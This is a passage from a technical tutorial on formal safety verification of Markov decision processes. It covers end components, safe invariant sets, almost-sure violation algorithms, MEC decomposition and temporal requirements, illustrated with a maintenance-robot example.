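An end component is safe if it contains no bad state. Bad states are treated as absorbing, so an end component that contains a bad state contains no other state, and every MEC is either safe or a single bad state. Without this convention, a MEC can contain both bad states and states where the agent could stay safe for ever. For example, if one of the 30 stations were bad but still led back to the depot, the only MEC would contain a bad state, although the robot could stay safe for ever by serving the other 29. Making the bad station absorbing removes it from that MEC and leaves a safe end component with the depot and the other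 29 stations.

### The safe end components of the maintenance agent

In variant B, the only safe end component is Parked with the action "stay". Degraded cannot belong to one, because "repair" can lead to Bad and "park" leads to Parked, and neither Bad nor Parked leads back to Degraded. Working cannot either, because "careful" can lead to Degraded and "fast" can lead to Bad. Idle is then ruled out too, because "start" leads to Working and "park" leads to Parked.

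Parked is also the only safe end component in variant A. The new action "park" in variant B lets the agent reach it, without creating a new end component. Whether a violation is certain therefore depends on both whether a safe end component exists and whether the agent can reach it.

Variant C has two safe end components, both maximal.

| States | Actions |
|---|---|
| Parked | stay |
| Idle, Working, Degraded | start, careful, repair |

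Because repair is perfect in variant C, "repair" always leads from Degraded to Idle. Degraded can therefore belong to a safe end component, and so can Working if the agent works carefully there. Such a component must contain all three states, because "start" leads from Idle to Working, careful work sometimes leaves a fault that leads to Degraded, and every repair leads back to Idle. The agent can thus keep taking jobs and stay safe for ever, whereas in variant B it has to stop working to do so.

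## Violation under some policy and under every policy

For an agent that chooses its actions, "will it eventually violate?" can mean four things. A violation may be almost sure under every policy or only some, or it may be impossible under every policy or only some. The graph determines all four answers. For the maintenance agent, starting in Idle, they are as follows.

| Question | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
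|---|---|---|---|
| Is a violation almost sure under every policy? | Yes | No | No |
| Is a violation impossible under some policy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a violation impossible under every policy? | No | No | No |
| Is a violation almost sure under some policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### When every policy leads to a violation

From a state s, a violation is almost sure under every policy if and only if no path leads from s to a safe end component. Such a path may use any available actions, but it cannot pass through a bad state, because bad states are absorbing.

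Suppose there is such a path. An agent that picks the actions along it has a non-zero chance of following it to the safe end component, where it can stay for ever by the stability theorem. This policy may still have a high probability of violation, but that probability is less than 1.

Now suppose there is no such path. By the fundamental theorem, the agent almost surely ends up in an end component reachable from s, whatever its policy. None of these components is safe, so each is a single bad state, and the agent almost surely violates.

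In variant A, the agent can reach Working, Degraded and Bad from Idle, but not Parked, which is the only safe end component. A violation is therefore certain under every policy, including those that use the whole history or pick actions at random. In variants B and C, the agent can move directly from Idle to Parked.

The termination conditions of Hart and colleagues covered only fair schedulers. Here every policy counts, including one that never uses some of its actions.

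### The safe invariant set

Repeated deletion finds the states from which some policy never violates. The algorithm starts with all the states that are not bad and deletes every state in which every available action may lead outside the set. Deleting states may cause others to fail this test, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. The remaining states form the safe invariant set, the largest set of non-bad states in each of which some action is certain to keep the agent inside the set.

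In variant A, the first round deletes Degraded, the second deletes Working, and the third deletes Idle, leaving only Parked. These three states are deleted for the same reasons that they contain no end component.

In variant B, the search deletes nothing because Degraded now has the action "park", Working has "careful", which leads only to Idle or Degraded, and Idle has "start". The safe invariant set therefore contains all four non-bad states, although Parked is still the only safe end component. The agent can always leave Degraded without risk, but it cannot keep returning there safely. In variant C, the set also contains all four states.

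The proof that the search is correct treats the remaining states and the deleted states separately. Every remaining state has an action whose outcomes all remain too, so an agent that starts in one and always picks such an action never leaves the set and never violates. For the deleted states, let q be the smallest non-zero transition probability, as before. If the search deletes a state in round k, each of its actions has an outcome that is either bad or deleted in an earlier round, and this outcome has probability at least q. From that state, the agent therefore reaches a bad state within k steps with probability at least q^k, whatever it does.

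So either some policy brings the risk to exactly zero, or the risk has a positive lower bound under every policy. In *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022) express this in terms of three goals: staying safe on every run, staying safe with probability one, and staying safe with probability arbitrarily close to one. In a finite decision process, an agent that can achieve any one of these goals from a given state can also achieve the other two from that state.

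In *Symbolic algorithms for qualitative analysis of Markov decision processes with Büchi objectives*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2012) call the bad and deleted states together the "random attractor", because chance can pull the agent from any of them towards a bad state. Computing this set takes time linear in the number of edges.

The round numbers also let other people check the result. Model checkers are large programs and may contain bugs, so *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can output a short proof that a much simpler program can verify. When the question is whether every policy carries some risk, the proof is a label for each state. Bad states are labelled 0. If a state has any other finite label, each of its actions must have at least one outcome with a smaller label. In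 variant A, the labels 1 for Degraded, 2 for Working and 3 for Idle pass this test, which proves that no policy can avoid the risk from any of these states. Parked is labelled infinity. The simpler program confirms that the agent can stay safe there by finding an action, "stay", whose outcomes are all labelled infinity.

### When the agent can reduce the risk but not remove it

If a state lies outside the safe invariant set but has a path into it, an agent starting there survives under the best policy with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The probability is above 0 because the agent may reach the set and stay there, and below 1 because every policy carries some risk of violation from a state outside the set.

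If no path leads from a state into the safe invariant set, violation is almost sure from that state under every policy. Every safe end component lies inside the safe invariant set, because its own actions keep the agent among non-bad states. Conversely, an agent that stays in the safe invariant set forever almost surely ends up in a safe end component. A state can therefore reach the safe invariant set exactly when it can reach a safe end component, so checking whether violation is unavoidable doesn't require computing end components. The algorithms that Forejt and colleagues give first find the safe invariant set by deletion and then remove every state with a path into it. Every policy violates almost surely from the remaining states.

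None of the three variants has a state in between, but small changes create some. If the agent in variant B could park only from Idle, Degraded and Working would no longer be in the safe invariant set. An agent starting in Working could finish the job carefully, repair the machine if necessary, and park once idle, with a risk of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Working fast and then parking carries the same risk, so the best chance of survival from Working is 99.9%.

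At the other extreme, suppose that a repair in variant A had one chance in a million of ending in Parked, with its chance of ending in Idle reduced to match. A violation would no longer be certain under every policy, but even under the best policy, which is always to work carefully, the agent would reach Parked before Bad only about once in ten thousand runs.

For states in between, the exact probabilities matter. Write x(s) for the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s. Then x is 1 for bad states and 0 in the safe invariant set, and for every other state

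x(s) = min over a of Σ δ(s, a)(t) × x(t), where a runs over the actions available in s and the sum over all states t.

In the version of variant B without parking from Degraded, x(Idle) is 0 and x(Degraded) is 0.01. From Working, careful work gives 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as fast work. If repairs went wrong with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, careful work would have twice the risk of fast work, and the agent should work fast. The best policy can depend on the exact transition probabilities, even though they don't affect which states have values strictly between 0 and 1.

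As with chains, the graph search has to come before the equations. Forejt and colleagues note that the equations have a unique solution once the states with value 0 are known. Without that step, they may have many solutions. For example, if variant C lacks the action "park", the agent can only work. Idle, Working and Degraded can then share any value v from 0 to 1 and satisfy all the equations, because careful work followed by a perfect repair keeps the agent among these three states. The correct value is 0, which the deletion search finds immediately.

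### When no policy can violate

A violation is impossible under every policy exactly when no path leads to a bad state, whichever actions it uses. If a path to a bad state exists, an agent that picks the actions along it has a non-zero chance of violating. One search backward from the bad states, along the edges of every action, finds all the states from which a violation is possible.

All three variants fail this test in every state except Parked. The action "fast", which leads from Working to Bad, is enough to explain the failure. In variant C, no other action leads to Bad, so if the designer removes "fast", no policy can violate from any of the four non-bad states. In variant B, the designer would also have to remove "repair". Variant A doesn't allow that removal, because "repair" is the only action in Degraded.

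### When some policy makes a violation certain

The opposite goal, reaching a bad state with probability one, is harder to analyse. A path to a bad state is not enough, because the agent may be diverted into a state from which it can no longer violate. It has to choose actions that might bring it closer to a bad state and cannot divert it permanently. Whether a diversion is permanent depends on what the agent can do afterwards.

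An algorithm with two loops deals with this.

1. Let Y be the set of all states.
2. Let X be the set of bad states. Add to X every state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in Y and at least one of whose outcomes lies in X. Repeat this until X stops growing.
3. If X is smaller than Y, replace Y with X and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

When the algorithm stops, Y contains exactly the states from which some policy violates almost surely. Doyen and van den Bogaard write the set in one line as

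νY. μX. T ∪ APre(Y, X).

Here T is the set of bad states, and APre(Y, X) is the set of states with an action that is certain to lead into Y and has a non-zero chance of leading into X. The symbols μ and ν stand for least and greatest fixed points. The algorithm reaches the least fixed point by growing X until it stops changing, and the greatest by shrinking Y until it stops changing.

The inner loop works backward from the bad states and collects the states from which the agent has some chance of violating while being certain to stay in Y. The outer loop then discards the rest. An action that might lead to a discarded state is no longer acceptable, and some states that relied on such an action may have no other, so the inner loop has to start again from the bad states.

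The second pass is necessary for a four-state process from Forejt and colleagues. A system can choose between two procedures for a task. The safe one finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails. Failure is the bad state. In the first pass, the inner loop finds the start, the point of choice and failure itself, so the outer loop discards only the finished state, which the system never leaves. In the second pass, neither procedure is allowed because both may lead to the discarded state, so only the failure state remains. No policy makes failure certain, and the highest probability of failure under any policy is 0.5.

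In the maintenance example, the first pass discards Parked and the second changes nothing, so in every variant some policy violates almost surely from Idle, Working and Degraded. In variant B, any policy that never parks does so. In variant C, an agent that never parks could still work carefully for ever, but one that also always works fast almost surely violates. If fast work in variant C could also trigger an automatic shutdown that led to Parked, however rarely, the second pass would rule out "fast" and no policy would violate almost surely.

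The algorithm is correct because each non-bad state in the final set Y has an action that keeps the agent in Y and leads, with probability at least q, to a state that entered X earlier in the last inner loop. An agent that always takes these actions never leaves Y, and from anywhere in Y it has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching a bad state within n steps, where n is the number of states, so by the block argument it almost surely violates. *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) uses much the same policy, in which the agent always takes the first edge of a shortest path to the target inside the set.

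Doyen and van den Bogaard prove that from any discarded state, every policy avoids a violation with probability at least q^n, which is stronger than showing that a violation is uncertain. States discarded in the first pass have no path to a bad state. From a state discarded in a later pass, each action either leads only to states discarded in the same pass or has a probability of at least q of leading to a state discarded earlier. The agent can therefore stay forever among the states of its own pass, none of which is bad, or at some point take an action that may lead to a state discarded earlier. Repeating this argument for each pass gives the bound. The bound can be very weak. For the four-state process it is 0.3^4, or about 0.008, while the true probability is 0.5.

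The same two loops solve the more general problem of whether an agent can visit a marked state infinitely often with probability one. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (van der Vegt, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem for systems built from many components. If the marked states are absorbing bad states, this is the same as reaching one with probability one. The paper also connects the result to finite chains by showing that the agent can do this exactly when, under some policy, every reachable state can still reach a marked state.

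Methods that avoid linear programming came later for violation under some policy than for violation under every policy. According to de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, researchers in the 1980s had polynomial-time graph methods for deciding whether a system reaches its target almost surely under all strategies. Deciding whether it does so under some strategy was reduced to linear programming in 1970, and de Alfaro and Vardi independently found methods without linear programming in the 1990s. Researchers in automated planning call this second problem strong cyclic planning, as Chatterjee and colleagues point out in their paper on planning problems.

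### Simple policies are enough

Forejt and colleagues use the fact that some deterministic memoryless policy always minimizes the probability of reaching a target, and another maximizes it. The proofs here construct such policies directly. To stay safe, the agent takes a fixed action in each state that keeps it in the safe invariant set. To violate almost surely, it takes a fixed action in each state that keeps it in Y and may bring it closer to a bad state. To have some chance of either outcome, it only has to follow a shortest path.

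A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so in a small example we can check them all. Variant A has two, one choosing "careful" in Working and the other "fast", and both violate almost surely from Idle. Variant B has two choices in each of Idle, Working and Degraded, which makes eight policies. From Idle, five of them never violate and three violate almost surely. In variant C, six never violate and two violate almost surely. In variants B and C, the agent can achieve a violation probability strictly between 0 and 1 from Idle, but only by randomising or using memory.

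One of finitely many policies is the best, so the agent can attain the highest probability of violation. If there are policies that violate with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1, such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, then some policy violates with probability 1. This holds when the agent faces only chance, but it can fail when two players choose at the same time. De Alfaro and colleagues describe a game in which one player hides behind a hill and wants to get home, while the other has a single snowball. In each round, the first player hides or runs and the second waits or throws. The first player is hit if they run while the second throws. If the first player runs with a very small probability in each round, the second can hardly time the throw, and the chance of getting home approaches 1 as that probability shrinks. No strategy achieves 1, because any positive probability of running carries some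 risk of being hit, and if the first player never runs, the second can wait forever.

### Working, parking and repairing

The three variants differ in what the agent must give up to avoid a violation. In variant A, the agent cannot avoid one, and in variant B it can do so only by eventually parking. Parked is the only safe end component in variant B, so under any policy, a run avoids a violation if and only if it ends in Parked, except for a set of runs with probability zero. To eliminate the risk entirely, the agent must work carefully and park no later than the first time a job leaves a fault behind. Since one job in ten leaves a fault, the agent completes at most ten jobs on average before it parks.

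It can do more jobs at some risk of violation. If it repairs the first fault and parks at the second, it starts 19.9 jobs on average and violates with probability 1%. With ten repairs, these figures rise to about 105 jobs and 9.6%. With no limit on repairs and no parking, it starts 1,000 jobs on average, and a violation is certain. Memoryless policies suffice to decide whether a violation is avoidable, but they may not give a designer the trade-off she wants, because counting repairs requires memory.

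In variant C, an agent that works carefully, repairs every fault and never parks does not violate on any run. Variant C differs from variant B only in removing the edge from Degraded to Bad, which has probability 0.01 in variant B. Lowering that probability without removing the edge would let the agent in variant B do more jobs at the same risk, but it would not let the agent work forever.

### Which question fits which agent

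If the policy is known and uses bounded memory, none of the four questions is quite the right one to ask. The policy turns the decision process into a finite chain, and the criterion for bottom components gives the answer for that policy. Considering all policies can still save work, because if every policy violates almost surely, so does this one, and if no policy can violate, neither can this one.

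Before training an agent, a designer should first check whether every policy violates almost surely. If so, no training or choice of reward can help, and the designer has to change the environment or the available actions, as variant B does by adding "park". If the starting state lies in the safe invariant set, some policy never violates, but the agent may not learn it and may violate during training. Many learning methods keep trying every available action with some small probability. An agent that does this in variant C, without the option to park, will sometimes work fast, and will almost surely violate if it never stops exploring. The block argument still applies if the agent changes its policy as it learns, provided that the probability of each action stays above some fixed positive minimum.

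If the designer assumes that the agent is adversarial, the existence of a safe policy is not reassuring, because the agent will not choose it. The designer needs to know whether any policy can lead to a violation. If one can, the two-loop algorithm determines whether the agent can also make a violation certain. Variants B and C look much safer than variant A when the agent cooperates, but an adversarial agent can make a violation certain in all three. Forejt and colleagues also use choices to represent parts of a system that are unknown or too complex to model. Nobody picks the best policy for those parts, so an assurance of safety has to cover every policy.

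If an opponent, rather than chance, chose the outcome of each action, the safe invariant set would stay the same, because it already allows for every possible outcome of the actions that keep the agent inside. But a violation that is certain when outcomes are random might no longer be certain. In variant A, the opponent could send the agent back to Idle after every job, and the violation would never happen.

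## Algorithms for finding end components and checking temporal requirements

The deletion search for the safe invariant set is enough to decide whether an agent can avoid a violation, and it doesn't compute end components. Other tasks do need them. Programs that calculate exact probabilities can give wrong answers unless they handle the MECs first. Whether an agent can do something infinitely often, such as work without ever committing a violation, depends on which end components it can reach.

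### The basic algorithm

The usual way to find all the MECs within a given set of states is to repeatedly delete actions and split the set. The version below follows *Efficient Formally Verified Maximal End Component Decomposition for MDPs* (Hartmanns, Kohlen and Lammich, 2025).

1. Delete every action that may lead outside the set.
2. Split the remaining states into strongly connected components, using only the remaining actions.
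3. Delete every action that may lead from its own component into another.
4. Set aside every component that lost no action in step 3. It is a MEC, unless it is a single state with no action left.
5. Return to step 2 with the other states, and stop when there are none.

On the non-bad states of variant A, step 1 deletes "fast" and "repair" because both can lead to Bad. The algorithm then finishes in three rounds.

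| Round | Components | Action deleted | Set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {Idle, Working}, {Degraded}, {Parked} | careful | Parked, a MEC; Degraded, which has no action left |
| 2 | {Idle}, {Working} | start | Working, which has no action left |
| 3 | {Idle} | none | Idle, which has no action left |

Only Parked remains. In variant C, however, step 1 deletes only "fast", because a repair can no longer go wrong. The first round finds two components, one containing Parked and the other containing Idle, Working and Degraded. It deletes "park" from Idle and Degraded, because that action leads to the other component, and sets Parked aside as a MEC. In the second round, Idle, Working and Degraded still form one component and no action leaves it, so they are the other MEC.

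In variant B, the algorithm also deletes "park", because an agent that parks cannot come back. Idle, Working and Degraded then lose all their actions, as in variant A, even though all three belong to the safe invariant set.

The algorithm never deletes an action that belongs to an end component. It deletes only actions that may lead from one strongly connected component into another. An end component that contains an action also contains every state the action may lead to and a path back from each, so those states are in the same strongly connected component as the state where the action is taken. A component that loses no action is closed and strongly connected, so it is an end component if it has any actions. It is maximal because no end component extends across two components.

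Each round sets aside at least one component because, as in a finite chain, some component has no transition leading out of it. A graph with n nodes therefore needs at most n rounds. Each round takes time proportional to the number of edges m, so the total is at most about n × m steps. For a million nodes and ten million edges, this bound is ten trillion steps, though few models take anywhere near a million rounds.

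### How the running time fell

Much of this work is repeated, because a round may delete a single action and then search the whole remaining graph again. By 2011 researchers had lowered the bound from n × m to the smaller of m^1.5 and m × n^(2/3). Chatterjee and Henzinger then gave an algorithm that takes time n², which improves on this bound for graphs with more than n^(4/3) edges. They adapted a technique for processing edge deletions in undirected graphs, which arranges the graph in a hierarchy so that the algorithm can find removable parts without searching the whole graph. For a million nodes, the n² bound is lower above a hundred million edges. With ten million edges, m^1.5 is lower, at about 32 billion steps.

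*Near-Linear Time Algorithms for Streett Objectives in Graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2019) made the next improvement by using a data structure that keeps track of the strongly connected components as edges are removed, so they don't have to be recomputed. The algorithm finds all the MECs in expected time proportional to m times a power of log n, averaged over its own random choices. Any algorithm has to read the whole graph, so further work could only remove the logarithmic factors.

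When a component splits, the algorithm must find which of the new components have no outgoing edges. It checks only the edges that touch the smaller components, which is enough because any edge from the largest component to another also touches a smaller one. Each smaller component has at most half the nodes of the old one, so a node can be in a smaller component at most log₂ n times, or about 20 times for a million nodes. Together, these checks therefore take at most about m log n steps.

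Keeping track of the components takes more time, with a bound of m × log⁴ n. If we ignore constant factors and take logarithms to base 2, log⁴ n is about 160,000 for a million nodes. With ten million edges, the older bound of m^1.5 is only about 3,200 times m, which makes it some 50 times smaller. Judging by the bounds alone, the near-linear algorithm's slower growth makes it faster only on enormous graphs.

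Model checkers have mostly kept to the basic algorithm. Chatterjee and Henzinger published a faster method in 2011 that runs several searches in lockstep, but according to Hartmanns and colleagues, no model checker had adopted it, probably because it is complicated to implement.

### Sets of states as decision diagrams

All these bounds assume that the computer can store the graph edge by edge. A system with 100 parts, each either working or broken, has 2^100 states, far too many to list. Symbolic algorithms work with sets of states instead, usually stored as binary decision diagrams. These are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions about the bits that encode a state, with identical sections stored only once. The set of states in which part 1 is broken takes one question, and the set in which exactly one part is broken takes about 200, because the only information needed from earlier answers is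 whether a broken part has already been found. Sets without such regularity can still need huge diagrams.

A symbolic algorithm can compute all the successors or all the predecessors of a set in one operation, and its complexity is normally measured by the number of these operations. To find a strongly connected component, it picks a state v and adds successors until the set stops growing. The resulting set F contains every state reachable from v. The algorithm then works backward from v within F to find the states that can also reach v, which form v's component. It can search the rest of F and the states outside F separately, because no component has states in both.

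The symbolic version of the basic algorithm, called BASIC, finds all the components this way before it deletes any actions. Bansal and Singh (2025), in *INTERLEAVE*, noticed that some deletions can happen earlier. Once F is known, their algorithm immediately deletes any action that may lead from outside F into F. Such an action belongs to no end component, because nothing in F leads back out. The algorithm also deletes any states and actions that this makes useless, and only then looks for components outside F.

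If v is Parked in variant C, with "fast" already deleted, then F contains only Parked. BASIC next finds the component consisting of Idle, Working and Degraded, deletes "park", and computes the component again to check whether it has split. INTERLEAVE deletes "park" first and computes the component once. This saving depends on the choice of v. If v is Idle, F contains all four states, and INTERLEAVE keeps "park" until it has found the component, so it also computes the component twice.

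The two algorithms have the same worst-case bound, so the argument for using INTERLEAVE depends on experiments. Bansal and Singh ran both, and a third algorithm called LOCKSTEP, on 368 models from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection. All three ran inside the model checker Storm and shared much of their code, with a time limit of four minutes per model.

| Algorithm | Models solved (of 368) | Average speed-up of INTERLEAVE on models both solved |
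|---|---|---|
| INTERLEAVE | 168 | – |
| BASIC | 149 | 3.81 times |
| LOCKSTEP | 128 | 6.41 times |

INTERLEAVE solved every model that either of the others solved, but it was slower than BASIC on 24 models. The speed-ups are averages of ratios, which a few very large ones can pull up. LOCKSTEP has the best worst-case bound of the three but solved the fewest models. None of the algorithms solved the other 200 models within the time limit.

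Hartmanns and colleagues remark that models in this collection rarely contain any nontrivial MECs. The comparison therefore mainly measures how quickly an algorithm can establish that a model has few or none, and it is weaker evidence of performance on models in which an agent can move around inside large end components.

### A machine-checked implementation

A mistake in the MEC routine could make a model checker report the wrong probability without warning. Hartmanns and colleagues therefore wrote a version of the basic algorithm and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each step. As far as they know, this is the first machine-checked correctness proof for MEC decomposition. They built the verified algorithm into mcsta, an existing model checker.

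The core of the proof is a list of facts that hold after every round. The components set aside so far and the remaining states partition the original state space. Every set-aside component is a MEC of the original process, and every MEC not yet found is still intact among the remaining states. The list of MECs is therefore complete when no states remain. To simplify the bookkeeping, the proof also counts a single state with no remaining action as a MEC. Further proofs connect this abstract algorithm to efficient low-level code, down to how the program packs numbers into 64-bit words. The final theorem covers every valid input with fewer than 2^62 states.

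Earlier projects built fully verified model checkers from scratch, but these were slower than the established tools and supported fewer features, so few people used them. Replacing one part of a popular tool at a time avoids this problem. On 61 models, most with between half a million and a hundred million states, the verified routine ran about as fast as the one it replaced. The old routine used 8.2% more memory on average and crashed on one model that the new one could handle.

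Users of mcsta no longer have to trust the code that finds the MECs. They still have to trust the code that reorders the results, merges target states and collapses each MEC into a single state, as well as the numerical calculation that follows. The reachability certificates described earlier can catch errors from any part of the tool, but the tool has to produce a new certificate for every model.

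### Spurious solutions

The algorithm collapses end components because they interfere with the equations for reachability. Let x(s) be the maximum probability, over all policies, of reaching a target from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is a target and 0 if s cannot reach one. For every other state, x(s) satisfies the same equation as the lowest probability of a violation, with max in place of min.

Suppose that a robot can walk safely between rooms A and B. From B it can also try a staircase, which takes it to its target with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends in a fall from which it cannot recover. The equations are

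x(A) = x(B) and x(B) = max(x(A), 0.6).

The correct value is 0.6 for both rooms, but any shared value from 0.6 to 1 also solves the equations. For example, values of 0.9 for A and B are consistent with each other, even though walking between the rooms never gets the robot any nearer to its target. The two rooms form an end component, where the robot can forever put off trying to reach the target, and the equations do not distinguish this from reaching it.

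Brázdil and colleagues point out that the true values are always the smallest solution. Value iteration, the default method in the main model checkers, approaches this solution from below. It starts with 0 for every non-target state and repeatedly puts the current values into the right-hand side. In the example it reaches 0.6 for B after one round and for A after two. In general, though, the values only approach the true ones, and until about a decade ago popular model checkers had no sound rule for when to stop. A bound on the number of rounds needed was known, but it grows exponentially and is far too high for most models.

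The remedy, which two groups found independently in 2014, is to compute upper bounds as well, starting from 1, and to stop when the two bounds are close enough. But in the example, the equations keep the upper bounds for both rooms at 1. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only thing that can prevent the bounds from meeting.

Collapsing solves this by replacing all the states of a MEC with a single state, whose actions are those that may lead out of the MEC. This doesn't change the highest probability, which is the same for all the states of a MEC because an agent inside can almost surely get from any of them to any other. In the example, the new state has only the staircase, its equation is x = 0.6, and the upper bound drops to 0.6 in one round. Once all the MECs are collapsed, an agent almost surely ends up in a state whose value is already known, whatever its policy.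 The equations then have only one solution, for much the same reason as in a chain, and both bounds approach it.

Finding the states with value 0 was enough to make the solution unique for the lowest probability of a violation, but it is not enough for the highest. Both rooms in the example have the value 0.6, and they still prevent a unique solution.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by discounting, which multiplies each value by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Hartmanns and colleagues note that MEC decomposition is then unnecessary. With a factor of 0.99, values shrink around a cycle, so the equations have a single solution. But that solution is not the probability of a violation. In the two-state chain with a risk of 0.001 per step, a violation is certain, yet its discounted value is only about 0.09, because most violations come late. A designer who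 reads that value as a probability would conclude that the system is 91% safe.

### Requirements about what happens for ever

In variant B, an agent avoids every violation by parking, but a designer would not want a maintenance agent to do this. A better requirement is that the agent never enters Bad and visits Working infinitely often.

The general method for such requirements uses an automaton, a machine that reads the states of a run one by one and changes its own state accordingly. Here the automaton moves to "seen" when it reads Working and to "waiting" when it reads Idle, Degraded or Parked. Once it reads Bad, it moves to "failed" and stays there, whatever it reads next. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if reading the run takes it to a marked state infinitely often. The marked state here is "seen", so the automaton accepts exactly the runs that meet the requirement.

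The model and the automaton then run side by side as a single process, called the product. Each state of the product pairs a model state with an automaton state. The agent has the same actions as before, with the same probabilities, and the automaton only updates its state as the model moves. An end component of the product is accepting if it contains a marked state.

By the fundamental theorem, the state-action pairs that a run of the product takes infinitely often almost surely form an end component, so the run meets the requirement only if that component is accepting. By the stability theorem, an agent that enters an accepting end component can stay there and almost surely visit the marked state infinitely often. The highest probability of meeting the requirement is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. The two-loop algorithm, with accepting end components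 in place of bad states, decides whether the agent can meet the requirement with probability one.

In this example, the automaton stores no information beyond the current state until the run fails, so an accepting end component is a safe end component that contains Working. Variant B has none, since its only safe end component is Parked, so the probability of staying safe and working for ever is 0 under every policy. In variant C, Idle, Working and Degraded form an accepting end component, so the agent can meet the requirement.

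Other requirements need an automaton whose state records past events. Suppose the designer adds that the machine may be in Degraded at most twice. The automaton now has to count, and the product contains a copy of Idle, Working and Degraded for each count. No copy within the limit has an end component containing Working, because careful work may raise the count, which never goes down, and fast work may lead to Bad. So even in variant C the agent meets the stricter requirement with probability 0. A memoryless policy in the product corresponds to a policy for the original process that needs to remember only the automaton's state.

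### Automata that guess

The automaton in the product usually has to be deterministic, meaning that its current state and the system state it reads determine its next state. Many requirements are easier to express with a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible next states and accepts a run if some sequence of choices leads to acceptance. In a random system, these choices can lead to a wrong probability. Suppose the requirement is that the next coin toss gives heads or tails. Every run satisfies it, so its probability is one. But if the automaton has to choose a side before the toss and gets stuck when the choice is wrong, it gets stuck half the time, and the product gives a probability of one half.

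Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every requirement of this kind, such as the requirement that the machine is in Degraded only finitely often, with no fixed limit. The standard remedies were more complicated automata, which could be much larger. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that it is enough to use an automaton that may guess at first but is deterministic once it has reached a marked state. To check that the machine is eventually never degraded, such an automaton guesses once that the last fault has happened. Guessing does no harm because the agent can wait to make this guess until it is in an end component where it can avoid Degraded forever.

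Another common form, the Streett condition, consists of pairs of requests and grants, and requires that if a request occurs infinitely often, its grant does too. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the basic method, which checks each MEC. If a MEC contains a request but not the corresponding grant, the agent must eventually avoid the request, so the algorithm removes the request states and looks for MECs in what is left. Once every remaining MEC contains the grant for each of its requests, the algorithm finds the states from which the agent can reach one of these MECs with probability one.

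In variant C, let Degraded be a request and Parked its grant. The MEC of Idle, Working and Degraded contains the request without the grant, so the algorithm removes Degraded. Careful work may then lead outside the set, so only Parked remains. An agent that has to answer recurring faults by parking must therefore eventually stop working. The method removes states and recomputes MECs many times, so a data structure that updates the MECs after each deletion makes it much faster. Chatterjee and colleagues use such a structure to check Streett conditions in expected near-linear time as well, measured by the size of the graph plus the length of the list of requests and grants.

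### What a longer requirement costs

The computation needed to check a requirement in linear temporal logic depends much more on the length of the formula than on the size of the model. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis quantified this difference for chains and for decision processes in which the requirement must hold with probability one under every policy.

| | Chain | Decision process |
|---|---|---|
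| Time, by size of the model | linear | quadratic |
| Time, by length of the requirement | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Hardness of the problem | complete for polynomial space | complete for doubly exponential time |

Algorithms can also compute the exact probability that a chain satisfies the requirement, in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the formula. For decision processes, the problem is complete for double exponential time. This means it is as hard as any problem solvable in that time, so no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case.

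Their method for decision processes builds an automaton for the runs that break the requirement and checks whether any policy gives these runs a probability above 0. Such a policy exists exactly when some path in the product leads to an accepting end component, so a reachability check is enough, without the two-loop algorithm. Translating the formula into an automaton that may guess causes one exponential blowup, and removing most of the guessing causes another. For chains, they avoid the second by simplifying the formula step by step, as described earlier.

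For a formula of length 10, two to the power of the length is about a thousand, while two to the power of that number has more than 300 digits. These are worst cases, and according to the paper, specifications tend to be short and programs large. The automaton for staying safe and working forever has three states, so the product is at most three times as large as the model.

### Systems built from components

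Engineers often assemble systems from smaller parts, which may help when the model itself is too large. Van der Vegt and colleagues consider models made of components with entrances and exits, joined in sequence, side by side, or in loops. They want to determine, without building the whole model, whether an agent can visit a marked state infinitely often with probability one.

For each entrance, it is enough to know which sets of exits the agent can confine itself to and whether it may pass a marked state on the way. The probabilities of the individual exits don't matter. A policy counts only if it cannot trap the agent, meaning that from every state the agent may reach, it can still reach an exit or a marked state.

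A single job of the maintenance agent can serve as a component. Its entrance is Idle, its exits are "done", "parked" and "bad", and Working is marked. The exit "done" leads back to the entrance for the next job. In variant C, an agent that works carefully and repairs any fault can leave only through "done". In variant B, the agent can limit its exits to "parked", or to "done" and "parked", but not to "done" alone, because a fault forces it to park or risk a violation.

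Van der Vegt and colleagues' first algorithm computes all the possible sets of exits for each component and then combines them. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of exits; a component with 20 exits, for example, has about a million sets of exits. If the number of exits is limited, the running time is polynomial in the number of components. The algorithm needs to analyse identical components only once. Computing exact probabilities this way is harder and can take more than polynomial time even with a fixed number of exits.

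The second algorithm keeps only one set of exits per entrance and runs in polynomial time. If the agent has two policies that cannot trap it, it can mix them at random and reach the exits of both without being trapped, so each entrance has a largest set of exits. The algorithm starts with these largest sets, discards the entrances from which the agent can no longer reach a marked state, and recomputes the sets without the exits that lead to discarded entrances. It repeats this until nothing changes, which is the two-loop algorithm applied to whole components.

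For the maintenance agent, the algorithm starts with all three exits. "Parked" and "bad" lead to states from which the agent never works again, so the algorithm rules them out and looks for a policy that uses only "done". In variant C it finds one, which passes through Working on every job. In variant B no such policy exists, and the algorithm discards the entrance as well. Van der Vegt and colleagues prove both algorithms correct but report no experiments, so it is not yet clear how much time the method saves on real systems.

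## How long a certain violation takes

A finite chain that is certain to violate can still run for centuries before it does. Its graph shows the smallest number of steps in which a violation can happen, but the rest of the timing depends on the transition probabilities.

### First-step equations

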